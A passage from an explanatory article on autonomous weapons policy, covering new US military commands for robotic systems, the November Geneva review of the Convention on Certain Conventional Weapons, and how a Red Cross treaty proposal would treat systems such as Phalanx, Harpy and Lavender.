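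A central headquarters could fix some of the faults that Replicator exposed, such as by requiring every boat to work with the same control software before anyone orders hundreds. But it might also weaken teaming, because infantry and pilots learn when to doubt a machine by training with it, and they would get less practice if the robots and their specialists belonged to a separate organisation. The Senate's proposal to give the command authority over testing creates another difficulty, because officers whose careers depend on fielding robots would help decide whether the robots are ready.

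On 1 October the Army's acting secretary ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and faster work on several kinds of equipment due by the 2028 fiscal year, including artillery, combat vehicles and machines for breaching defences. The breaching machines could meet Robert Work's goal of sending an unmanned system first through a breach, though about two years after his deadline. It is unclear from the Army's term "autonomous fires" whether a person would select each target.

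### Two more years in Geneva

From 16 to 21 November, governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They had been discussing autonomous weapons under the treaty for more than ten years, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on these weapons by the end of 2026. Anews reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding.

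This mandate differs considerably from one to negotiate a treaty. Experts can finish an instrument that is only a non-binding declaration, like the one the United States proposed in 2023. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding agreement remained possible, but she was disappointed that procedural disputes had stopped the conference from reviewing how countries apply the existing treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

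In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A majority of that size can pass a resolution in the General Assembly, but the Geneva conference works by consensus, so a few governments can block a mandate that most others want. Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient, and in 2023 it and India were among the four countries that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States supported that resolution but has generally preferred voluntary measures to a treaty.

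The existing-law argument has some force, since a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already unlawful to use in a city. Existing law does not say, however, how predictable a weapon must be or whether a machine may select people as targets. The Red Cross wants a treaty to settle both points. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Several systems already in use or development show where the lines might fall:

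| System | Probable treatment under the Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|
| Phalanx gun firing automatically at missiles | Allowed, with restrictions |
| Harpy searching a wide area for radars | Allowed, with restrictions, if its users can predict what it will attack |
| Sentry gun that opens fire on people by itself | Banned |
| Drone that homes in on a lorry its pilot has confirmed | Not covered, because the pilot selected the target |
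| Maven or Lavender | Not covered, because an officer approves each attack |

Rules like these would not have applied to the missiles that hit the school in Minab or to the bombing of people on Lavender's list. Governments could regulate targeting software separately, for instance by requiring a minimum check before each attack, but the Geneva mandate concerns weapons.

The experts' two-year term ends in late 2028. By then the Autonomous Warfare Command should have been operating for about a year, and the Army's new equipment should have reached its units if it arrives on time. Governments that have already bought autonomous weapons may be less willing to restrict them.

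The 163 states could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single government could block it. Other groups of countries did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.
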